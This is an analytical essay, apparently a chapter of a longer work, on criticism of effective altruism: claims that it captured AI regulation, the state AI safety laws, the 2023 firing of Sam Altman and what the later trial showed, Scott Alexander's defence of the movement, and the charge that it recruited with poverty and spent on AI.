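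Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gave the critics direct evidence when he told Politico that very few of the people who warned him about existential threats asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. He believed their warnings were sincere. Hanson called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Civil rights groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said they were up against a far more organised network.

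It is less clear that this imbalance changed what the government did. Politico reported that RAND had played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but the order also dealt with many of the present harms that worried the critics. Congress never adopted the licensing plan. In June 2026 it was still preparing to consider AI legislation, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* notes that few bills on technology ever get out of committee, so Congress might not have passed a law on present harms even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

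Open Philanthropy's effect on researchers may have been larger. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre said that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first of these grants, in 2016, and that none of them were for existential risks. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Several other researchers would criticise the movement only anonymously, for fear of losing their funding. Their anonymity makes their claims hard to check, but their fear suggests that a funder can influence what researchers say without asking them to.

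### Other groups that paid for staff

One commenter on Politico's investigation guessed, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky next to other companies and foundations that court congressional staff. In December, Politico published some of the relevant evidence. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI staffers in Congress through the nonprofit American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (Akin Gump, 2023) lists where the association's six fellows worked, including the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, who also had Horizon fellows.

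Shaw later found that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes how a group whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI paid for tours of AI companies.

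So the hunch seems right about how common such arrangements are. Horizon looks better than the industry groups in one respect, because its main funder had far less to gain financially. But it looks worse than the trips in that a fellow spends months in an office, much longer than a trip to Austin lasts. Pointing out that Google does the same is a poor defence of Horizon, since Stretton's rule would bar Google's fellows too. Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts, which Zwetsloot told Bordelon he hoped it would do.

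The movement's opponents in the industry were soon winning. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it. If the advisers ever "took over Washington", as Bordelon's headline had claimed, they did not keep control for long. The campaign also shows that some big technology companies did not expect to benefit from the movement's rules, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have expected to.

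### Chips and the White House

The Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon again in late 2025, focusing on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support them. Horizon had publicised one fellow's work supporting export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another's research on them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both later received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

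The article shows that some fellows worked on policies the movement favours, but not that they changed any. National security hawks wanted export controls for their own reasons. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some of its fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic claims about AI. The bill also fits the capture theory only loosely. Companies that buy chips, such as OpenAI, would presumably gain from getting them first, but Altman had argued that American firms were not short of high-end chips.

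On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Clark that, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people had to understand before they could tame it.

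Raji and Sacks made similar accusations for opposite reasons. Raji wanted the government to regulate present harms and feared that licensing would get in the way, while Sacks objected to the states' new rules. As a venture capitalist, Sacks also had a financial interest in start-ups, but that is no reason to dismiss what he said.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reported that Dario Amodei rejected the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that Hoffman, a prominent investor, defended the company. None of these replies settles whether the laws Anthropic supported hurt start-ups.

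### What the state laws require

People use "regulatory capture" for two opposite complaints. One is that established companies want rules so demanding that rivals can't meet them, as Raji feared with licensing. The other is that companies get rules too weak to restrain anyone. A critic who makes the first complaint about every strict law and the second about every lenient one can never be proved wrong, so it is important to ask which complaint fits a particular law.

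The state law most relevant to Sacks's complaint is California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks before Sacks made the complaint. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before Newsom signed it. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that New York and Illinois also use, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most start-ups earn far less than that, so this law is poor evidence that Anthropic was using the states to crush them. But Sacks was complaining about a wave of state laws, and some of the others may well have burdened start-ups more.

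The law fits the opposite complaint better. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, siding with technology companies that called it too rigid. VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) reported that Anthropic described the new requirements as practical safeguards that many companies already followed voluntarily. It is easy for companies to support a law that requires what they already do, but the law also stops them from quietly dropping those practices when competition gets harder.

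Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish basic facts about the model, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, pay an independent auditor to check each year that they follow it.

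This is close to what Levine had predicted. The most expensive duty is the audit, and a newcomer can train a powerful model without one until its revenue passes $500 million. If audits cost $5 million a year, the figure used above for a licence, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them. Few companies now have to meet even the lighter duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

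SB 315 has no licensing requirement, so it does not show that Raji was wrong about licensing. The nearest thing is a disclosure statement that large developers must file before operating in Illinois. They must list names, addresses and owners, but they do not have to prove that a model is safe. The law does show that lawmakers can write safety rules that spare small companies. It provides little evidence about the influence of Horizon's fellows, because they worked in Washington.

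OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI wanted a national standard aimed at the most capable models, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The companies' support is weaker evidence than either side might like, because a company could give the same testimony whether it agreed with a rule, preferred one standard to fifty, or hoped to avoid something stricter.

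The opposition to the Illinois bill is more informative. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that three technology trade groups fought the bill, and that New York had dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. If mandatory audits clearly benefited big technology companies, their trade groups would probably not have worked so hard to stop them.

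Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315*, which cites local reporting, says that lawmakers also negotiated amendments directly with Anthropic and with Senate Republicans. At least one change made the law stricter. The Republican leader had complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, and later amendments specified who could serve, according to Capitol News Illinois. The final law requires auditors to be competent in AI safety and bars them and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

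The argument that the law is too weak rests on other provisions. Auditors check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company that promises little can pass more easily, although the law lists subjects the plan must cover. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the larger fine is 0.6% of that revenue, and the percentage is lower for bigger companies. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI governance at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that many of the requirements were "modest" for technology of this scale.

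In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. According to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and AB 1405 sets up a registry for checking the credentials of AI auditors. The registry could make audits more trustworthy if it keeps out unqualified auditors. Any company can ignore the voluntary standards, so they can't shut a start-up out of the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by supporting SB 813.

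## The firing of Sam Altman, 2023: the movement blamed for the crisis at OpenAI

Five weeks after Politico described Open Philanthropy's reach in Washington, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who removed him had close ties to effective altruism, and many journalists concluded that the movement's fear of AI had nearly destroyed the industry's leading company.

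The four were Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The board's other two members were Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost his seat the same day and then resigned from the company.

Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's profit-making company. The board's duty was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people in any subject, benefits all of humanity. It could dismiss Altman without asking the investors, although Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

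Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### The directors' ties to the movement

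Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) called the turmoil the movement's "second major crisis in a year", after FTX. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, a Fortune newsletter on cryptocurrency, Roberts (2023) noted that for the second November in a row, a start-up founded by a man named Sam had imploded. Gulf Times also used the movement to explain the crisis, and reminded readers that a jury had just convicted Bankman-Fried. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a struggle between "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who play down the danger of AI. According to Quillette, The Wall Street Journal also linked the chaos to the movement, and OpenAI responded that effective altruism was not one of its values.

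Some of these writers were more cautious than their headlines suggested. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, complained that the board had "torched $80B of value", and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the coup had "backfired spectacularly" for the movement. Both made their criticism conditional, because neither knew whether worries about safety had motivated the board.

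Toner and McCauley did have ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded her think tank. Scott Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten later that month, traces her seat to Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and William MacAskill had named her that year among its "senior figures". OpenAI had told a journalist in September that "none of our board members are effective altruists", which is hard to accept in McCauley's case.

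Semafor also counted D'Angelo. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar worries about AI. But working with one of the movement's donors doesn't make someone a member. Sutskever also worried about AI but had no direct affiliation with the movement. Toner and McCauley held only two of the six votes, so they could not have dismissed Altman without both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

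### What the directors objected to

Reporters had little evidence about motives that weekend. The New York Times reported that Sutskever thought Altman was neglecting the dangers of AI, but also resented his own reduced role. A dispute over safety was a reasonable first guess, because the board had a duty to humanity, two of its members came from a movement worried about extinction, and the board would not explain what Altman had been less than candid about.

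People close to the events soon denied that AI safety was the reason for the firing. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a "breakdown in communication". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety. Toner also said in an interview that Altman's attitude to AI safety was not the reason. Lightcap may have wanted to calm customers and Toner to protect the movement, but they gave the same answer despite having been on opposite sides.

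OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about safety, security, finances or how fast the company was moving. It found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in November and had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

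OpenAI did not release the full report, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted. The new board commissioned the review after Altman's return, and a company that sells AI would like the public to believe that nobody was worried about its products. The finding that the old board stated its reasons accurately is more persuasive, because Altman had little to gain from it. Taylor, the new chairman, also told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

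More detailed evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo about Altman for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. He had already told the three directors this, and one or more of them had asked him for screenshots to support it. The memo was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

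The person who assembled the case against Altman came from outside the movement. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had similar complaints, and testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley said in a video deposition that the directors had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives.

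Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer questioned him about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about what OpenAI owed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

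### Where safety came in

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. A paper by Toner that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety also caused friction. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that he had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

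David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no board could accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid witness and assumed the facts were as Musk's lawyer had described them. Still, his answer shows how a complaint about honesty can involve safety without being a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

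The directors' views on AI may have made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they couldn't believe. McCauley testified that the board doubted its own oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

The movement may have influenced the decision, since it had helped shape the views of two directors. But the evidence contradicts the simpler story that effective altruists removed Altman because he was building AI too fast.

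It also weakens the comparison with FTX. Leaders of the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried, who turned out to be a fraud, whereas Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman because they had stopped trusting him.

Critics have better evidence that the directors acted clumsily. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision, warned none of the important people affected, given Altman no chance to answer, and not expected to destabilise the company. Semafor's reporter wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and cited an early report that the board had not thought it needed lawyers or communications staff. But D'Angelo, who ran his own company, took part in the same decision, so effective altruists' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

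Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor reported that he now doubted the wisdom of running companies on the movement's principles. His remark is also an argument for government regulation, which many people in the movement already wanted. Tallinn was right that the governance was fragile, whatever the directors' motives. They had full legal authority over Altman but could not use it once the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

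### Alexander's list

Alexander's essay responded to the mockery that followed. He joked that people now agreed only that the movement had done nothing except endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the coup at OpenAI. He then listed its achievements, counting anything the movement had paid for or carried out. His footnotes give his reasons, some of which are much stronger than others.

| Field | Achievement | Basis |
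|---|---|---|
| Health | Treated 25 million cases of parasitic infection | About $50 million in grants, less half for overheads, at $1 per child |
| Health | Gave 5 million people clean water | A grant to expand a programme from 4 million people to 9.5 million |
| Animals | Moved 400 million chickens out of cages | Half of an estimated 800 million, since other groups shared the work |
| Animals | Freed 500,000 pigs from tiny crates | A compromise between estimates of 300,000 and 700,000 |
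| AI | Founded the field of AI safety | Endorsements from leading researchers and executives |
| AI | Helped persuade OpenAI to give 20% of its resources to a safety team | No footnote |

Alexander's most important figure was 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, claimed to have prevented 185,000 deaths, and he thought GiveWell's evaluation made this credible. He credited the movement with the foundation's work because GiveWell supplied about $90 million of its roughly $100 million in annual revenue. He then added the Malaria Consortium, to which effective altruists had given about $100 million a year for several years. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death prevented, that would save 20,000 lives a year.

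Two years of those grants would bring the total to 225,000, so 200,000 is a cautious round figure based on his inputs. If the movement gets only 90% of the credit for the foundation's nets, the total is still about 206,000. The bigger uncertainty is how much of this would have happened anyway. Some donors would have found malaria charities without the movement, and their gifts shouldn't count towards its impact. But even half of 200,000 would be an extraordinary result for a movement little more than ten years old.

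Alexander estimated that the movement was saving about 50,000 lives a year. To make that number vivid for American readers, he pointed out that ending American gun deaths, curing AIDS and melanoma in the United States and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September would together save about 44,000. He thought newspapers ignored the malaria work because the people it saved lived in poor countries, so readers who knew the movement only from the news would hear only about its failures.

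He called those failures "comparatively minor" and wasn't sure that they cancelled out "the effect of saving one life, let alone 200,000". The comparison with 200,000 lives is much easier to defend than the comparison with one. In 2015 Jeff Kaufman had cited the American regulators' standard of about $9 million to prevent one death. By that standard, each billion dollars that FTX's customers lost was as bad as about 110 deaths. The movement did not commit the fraud, and saving 200,000 lives would outweigh it many times over, but the fraud was clearly worse than a single death.

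The list is a good answer to the claim that the movement only causes scandals. But it doesn't show that the AI work was wise, because a movement can do well in one area and make bad decisions in another.

Many of the AI entries also describe influence rather than results. Alexander counts seats on OpenAI's board, control of Anthropic and a reputation for having taken over Washington, but influence is only an achievement if people use it well. He lists the board seats as a success even though he lists their best-known use, Altman's dismissal, as a failure. He also writes that the movement had "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend", which concedes more than the evidence supports. Toner and McCauley were only two of the four directors who remained after the dismissal, and Alexander says in a footnote that he isn't sure how to count D'Angelo.

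Some of the movement's influence did not last. OpenAI later disbanded the safety team that was supposed to receive a fifth of its resources. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about the closure, had worried after Altman's return that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Another example of the influence, the training method RLHF, had helped make ChatGPT possible, so some people who fear AI consider it harmful.

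Pablo (2023) shared the essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on the EA Forum, where the commenter elifland agreed that the movement had done some very good things but doubted that the essay showed the movement's overall effect was positive. The commenter argued that the most committed members mostly thought long-term risks mattered more than malaria, and that 200,000 lives is a small number by their standards. It is 0.0025% of the world's population, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should value saving that many lives about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. Altman's dismissal might have raised or lowered that risk by more, and nobody knew which.

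Another forum member replied that Alexander was arguing from premises outsiders accept, which is a fair way to persuade them. But elifland read the title as claiming that the movement had succeeded on its own terms. Alexander later admitted a mistake, and elifland said this addressed part of the criticism. The objection about scale still stands, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can't cite malaria nets to settle whether the movement's work on AI has helped.

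### Should the charity and the AI work separate?

In the comments on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten, one reader described a common feeling that effective altruism was admirable when it focused on saving more lives per dollar and went wrong when it turned to AI. The reader asked whether it should formally split into an "Effective Charity movement" and an "Existential Risk movement". Several others liked the idea. One said that donors' best protection against swindlers was a measurable result, which malaria nets offer and AI safety does not. Another said that people who expect to prevent distant crises should have handled a boardroom dispute better.

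Others objected that AI companies already struggled to control their products, and that people should judge a danger by how serious it is rather than by how embarrassing it sounds. They were right about the danger, but a reader could agree with them and still want two movements.

Alexander had partly answered the proposal in the essay. He compared effective altruism to the Democratic Party, which favours both gun control and abortion rights, without using either to disguise the other, because people who hold one view usually hold the other. He argued that, similarly, people who work out which causes matter most tend to end up caring about both tropical disease and AI, and are natural allies because few others care about either. He was proud of the AI work as well as the charity, and did not want readers to forgive the AI work for the sake of the charity.

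If the same habits of thought produced both kinds of work, success with malaria is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but it is weak because, as Kaufman had warned, AI safety lacks the feedback that corrects mistakes in malaria work. A commenter under the essay pointed out that someone who gives to a long-shot project for the distant future can spend the rest of their life enjoying the feeling that they are saving the world, since nothing will ever prove them wrong.

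MacAskill gave a more practical answer when the psychologist Steven Pinker complained about the movement's "AI doomerism". Effective altruism, he wrote, was "not a package of particular views", and someone could support it while doubting that AI was dangerous. He said that most of the movement's money still went to global health, including over $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommended, and that he divided his own donations between causes.

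Donors who want to fund only the charity work can therefore already do so by giving to a malaria programme. A formal split would do more for reputations than for donors, because the next quarrel at an AI company would be less likely to embarrass people who distribute bed nets. It would also make it harder to compare very different causes and move money to the best one, as the movement's founders set out to do.

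## Techdirt, 2024: the charge of recruiting for poverty and spending on AI

In April 2024, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, argued in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that the movement's founders had cared most about existential risk all along and had used global poverty to attract donors and recruits. She called the movement a "Trojan horse" and wrote that its founders had planned to mislead people "from day one". Her account contradicted that of the readers who wanted effective altruism to split in two, who assumed that it had begun as a charity movement and taken up AI later.

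This was an opinion piece by a committed critic, but she built it from members' own words. She relied heavily on Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp, who had already published much of the same evidence. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) drew on four years of reading the movement's public writing without taking part in it. She analysed 4,836 documents, including 1,197 from three forums where members talked to one another. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than on their own forums. Her method is good at showing what people wrote and when, but weaker on their motives, because they had no chance to explain old comments.

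### What the founders believed and what they told the public

Toby Ord met Nick Bostrom in 2003 and thinks Bostrom told him about existential risk that same day. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. Nick Beckstead co-founded the organisation's first American chapter in 2010. He talked to reporters about ending global poverty while writing a doctoral thesis about the far future. Robert Wiblin, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, had been blogging about AI risk since 2009.

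These dates count against the common story that Silicon Valley donors diverted a poverty movement towards AI. But they don't show that the concern for poverty was fake, since people can care about both. The pledge that Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries, and Ord was giving away much of his income.

William MacAskill's record is more awkward. In November 2012 he wrote on LessWrong that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", reducing existential risk matters far more than relieving poverty. Weiss-Blatt quoted the whole sentence once but dropped the "if" in her conclusion, which made the ranking appear to be his own. But he also wrote that people who thought about effective altruism commonly came to see existential risk as one of the most important causes. Over the next three years, his newspaper columns and first book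 introduced the public to a movement that seemed to be mainly about poverty.

In 2022 MacAskill told readers that he had taken a long time to come around to longtermism, and that he had tried to write the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2012, since he may have found the argument powerful long before he accepted it, and someone can care a great deal about existential risk without being a longtermist. But few readers of the 2022 account would guess how well he already knew the argument in 2012.

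Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt also collected comments about how members should present the movement.

| Year | Writer | Position | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | "Utilitymonster" | A leader of Giving What We Can | Career advisers should talk about lives saved in public and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk |
| 2013 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of MIRI | Other causes mattered only for bringing people to "the actual plot" |
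| 2015 | Scott Alexander | Blogger | Members should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public |
| 2017 | Ozy Brennan | Blogger | People who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions that used poverty as the example |
| 2018 | Jonas Vollmer | Co-founder of the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving | The group gave priority to the long-term future, but poverty charities were easier to raise money for |

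The 2011 comment is the most damaging because its writer, Utilitymonster, held a position in the movement and was recommending a deliberate omission. A high-school student had noticed that the project that became 80,000 Hours talked only about saving lives, and Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right. Utilitymonster also estimated that 10–15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were heavily interested in existential risk. If so, most of those who had pledged money had probably joined to help the poor, while some of their leaders had other priorities.

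The rest of the evidence looks more like an argument about publicity than a plan to hide the interest in AI. Yudkowsky and Alexander did not run the movement's main organisations. In 2015 Yudkowsky complained that putting AI in the movement's public image was "shooting yourself in the foot", which he would not have needed to say if everyone had been hiding it. That summer the organisers of EA Global had Elon Musk and Bostrom discuss AI on stage in front of reporters. Brennan wanted members to name the cause they really thought best, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI wasn't sure that malaria nets should be the movement's public face.

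Weiss-Blatt also wrote that Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI in 2016 only looked like a change. But it was a real change for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky had criticised MIRI in 2012, and he publicly explained why he changed his mind.

### A funnel borrowed from marketing

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism used a funnel, an idea from marketing, to describe how people become involved in the movement. Its levels are the audience, followers, participants, contributors and the core, with the leadership at the centre. Someone in the audience has heard the basic ideas and finds them interesting. A participant has often pledged a tenth of their income, and a member of the core usually chooses a career to suit the movement's aims. Guidance on the movement's website said it was more important to bring "a few people all the way through the funnel"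 than to move everyone one stage further.

These levels measure commitment, not opinions about AI. Gleiberman matched them to causes, with poverty at the wide end and AI at the narrow end. A report on the movement's 2017 survey gave her some support, observing that newcomers related most easily to poverty and that AI seemed "more appealing with time and further exposure".

She argued that the movement's vocabulary eases people from global poverty to AI risk. Newcomers first learn that all lives matter equally wherever people live, which is a reason to buy malaria nets for distant countries, and later that they matter equally whenever people live, which is a reason to protect future generations. "Evidence and reason" first suggests randomised trials, and later includes guesses about the probability of events that have never happened. Gleiberman calls this shared language a "credibility bridge"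 because people's trust in the first kind of work carries over to the second. She thinks the people who cross it are being indoctrinated.

That word is too strong for what she describes, because each step is an argument that a listener can reject, as Jeff Kaufman did when he went on favouring poverty charities. Teachers of most subjects start with easy cases, but a teacher who hides where the lessons are leading takes away the student's chance to object.

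### When leaving something out becomes deception

A walking club might advertise easy riverside walks even though its leaders prefer mountains and hope members will come to prefer them too. If the riverside walks take place, the club hasn't cheated anyone by leaving mountains off its poster. But a leader misleads a newcomer if he offers her impartial advice about where to walk when he has already decided to send her up a mountain. And he cheats her if he takes her donation for repairing the river path and spends it on climbing ropes.

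Weiss-Blatt accused the founders of misleading donors, but she gave no example of anyone raising money for malaria nets and spending it on AI, and donations to the Against Malaria Foundation paid for nets.

She had better evidence of misleading advice. Sam Hilton, who used to organise groups for the movement, wrote in 2020 about feeling uncomfortable because an 80,000 Hours career coach seemed to have a "hidden agenda" to push AI. In 2017 an anonymous former employee of one of the movement's organisations reported hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was "just what we do to get people in the door". Outsiders can't check this account, but the former employee was still active in the movement and found the attitude disturbing.

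Effective altruists usually reply that the movement was always meant to follow arguments to unexpected causes. They call this cause neutrality, a commitment to doing the most good rather than to any particular way of doing it. Gleiberman quotes a member who came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk, and "never felt duped". Weiss-Blatt left that comment out. Gleiberman also wrote that she had no doubt everyone working for the movement sincerely believed they were doing good, which is hard to reconcile with the Trojan horse charge.

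But Gleiberman answers the appeal to neutrality by arguing that vague phrases such as "doing good" give leaders the excuse that they never promised to end poverty. She also thinks that asking people to take unusual ideas seriously means, in practice, asking them to take one particular set of ideas seriously. An adviser who has already reached a conclusion can still be neutral in the movement's sense if he reached it by comparing causes fairly. He misleads people only if he lets them think he is still undecided.

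This makes disclosure important, and the movement's record on it improved. In 2019 its EA Hub website published advice for members on talking to newcomers. The advice was to mention a wide range of causes, because someone who had heard only about poverty might "feel misled" at an event about speculative research. People in the movement therefore knew about the problem by then, and some were trying to fix it.

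Before that, the disclosures were in old forum posts, which anyone could read but few readers of MacAskill's columns would have searched for. Even Peter Singer may have misjudged his allies' interest in AI, which, according to Gleiberman, he apparently took for a thought experiment. Singer's 2015 book on the movement ended with a chapter on Bostrom's arguments, which he described as "the further reaches" of philosophical conversations.

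One of the movement's harshest former members, strangecosmos, remembers its early years quite differently from Weiss-Blatt. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, strangecosmos describes being one of the first people to take the 10% pledge and co-organising a university group in the mid-2010s. The group concentrated on global poverty, and the writer complains that the movement has since largely dropped the poor in favour of other concerns, including artificial general intelligence. This account suggests that at least some local groups did focus on poverty, whatever the founders were saying on forums. The writer also remembers a 2016 call in which a representative of a support network told the organisers to tie students' self-worth to how much they did for the movement, which would be manipulation whichever cause the students ended up with.

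### DeBoer's shell game

A few months before Weiss-Blatt's article, the essayist Freddie deBoer had accused the movement of a different trick in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. In a shell game, a street swindler keeps moving a pea from one cup to another so that the player can never find it. DeBoer thought the movement's defenders did something similar. He pointed out that its stated aim, to do good effectively, is shared by everyone who sincerely gives to charity. Its best work, such as malaria prevention, also has plenty of supporters outside the movement. He argued that its odd projects set it apart, such as the fear of an AI apocalypse and a proposal to drive predators to extinction for the sake of their prey. But when he attacked these, people told him to ignore the weirdos.

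He thought sensible charity protected the movement's odder projects from criticism, and he wanted to keep the malaria nets without the philosophy. Truthdig published the same essay under a harsher title, *The Effective Altruism Scam 2.0*, though the argument does not depend on anyone having lied.

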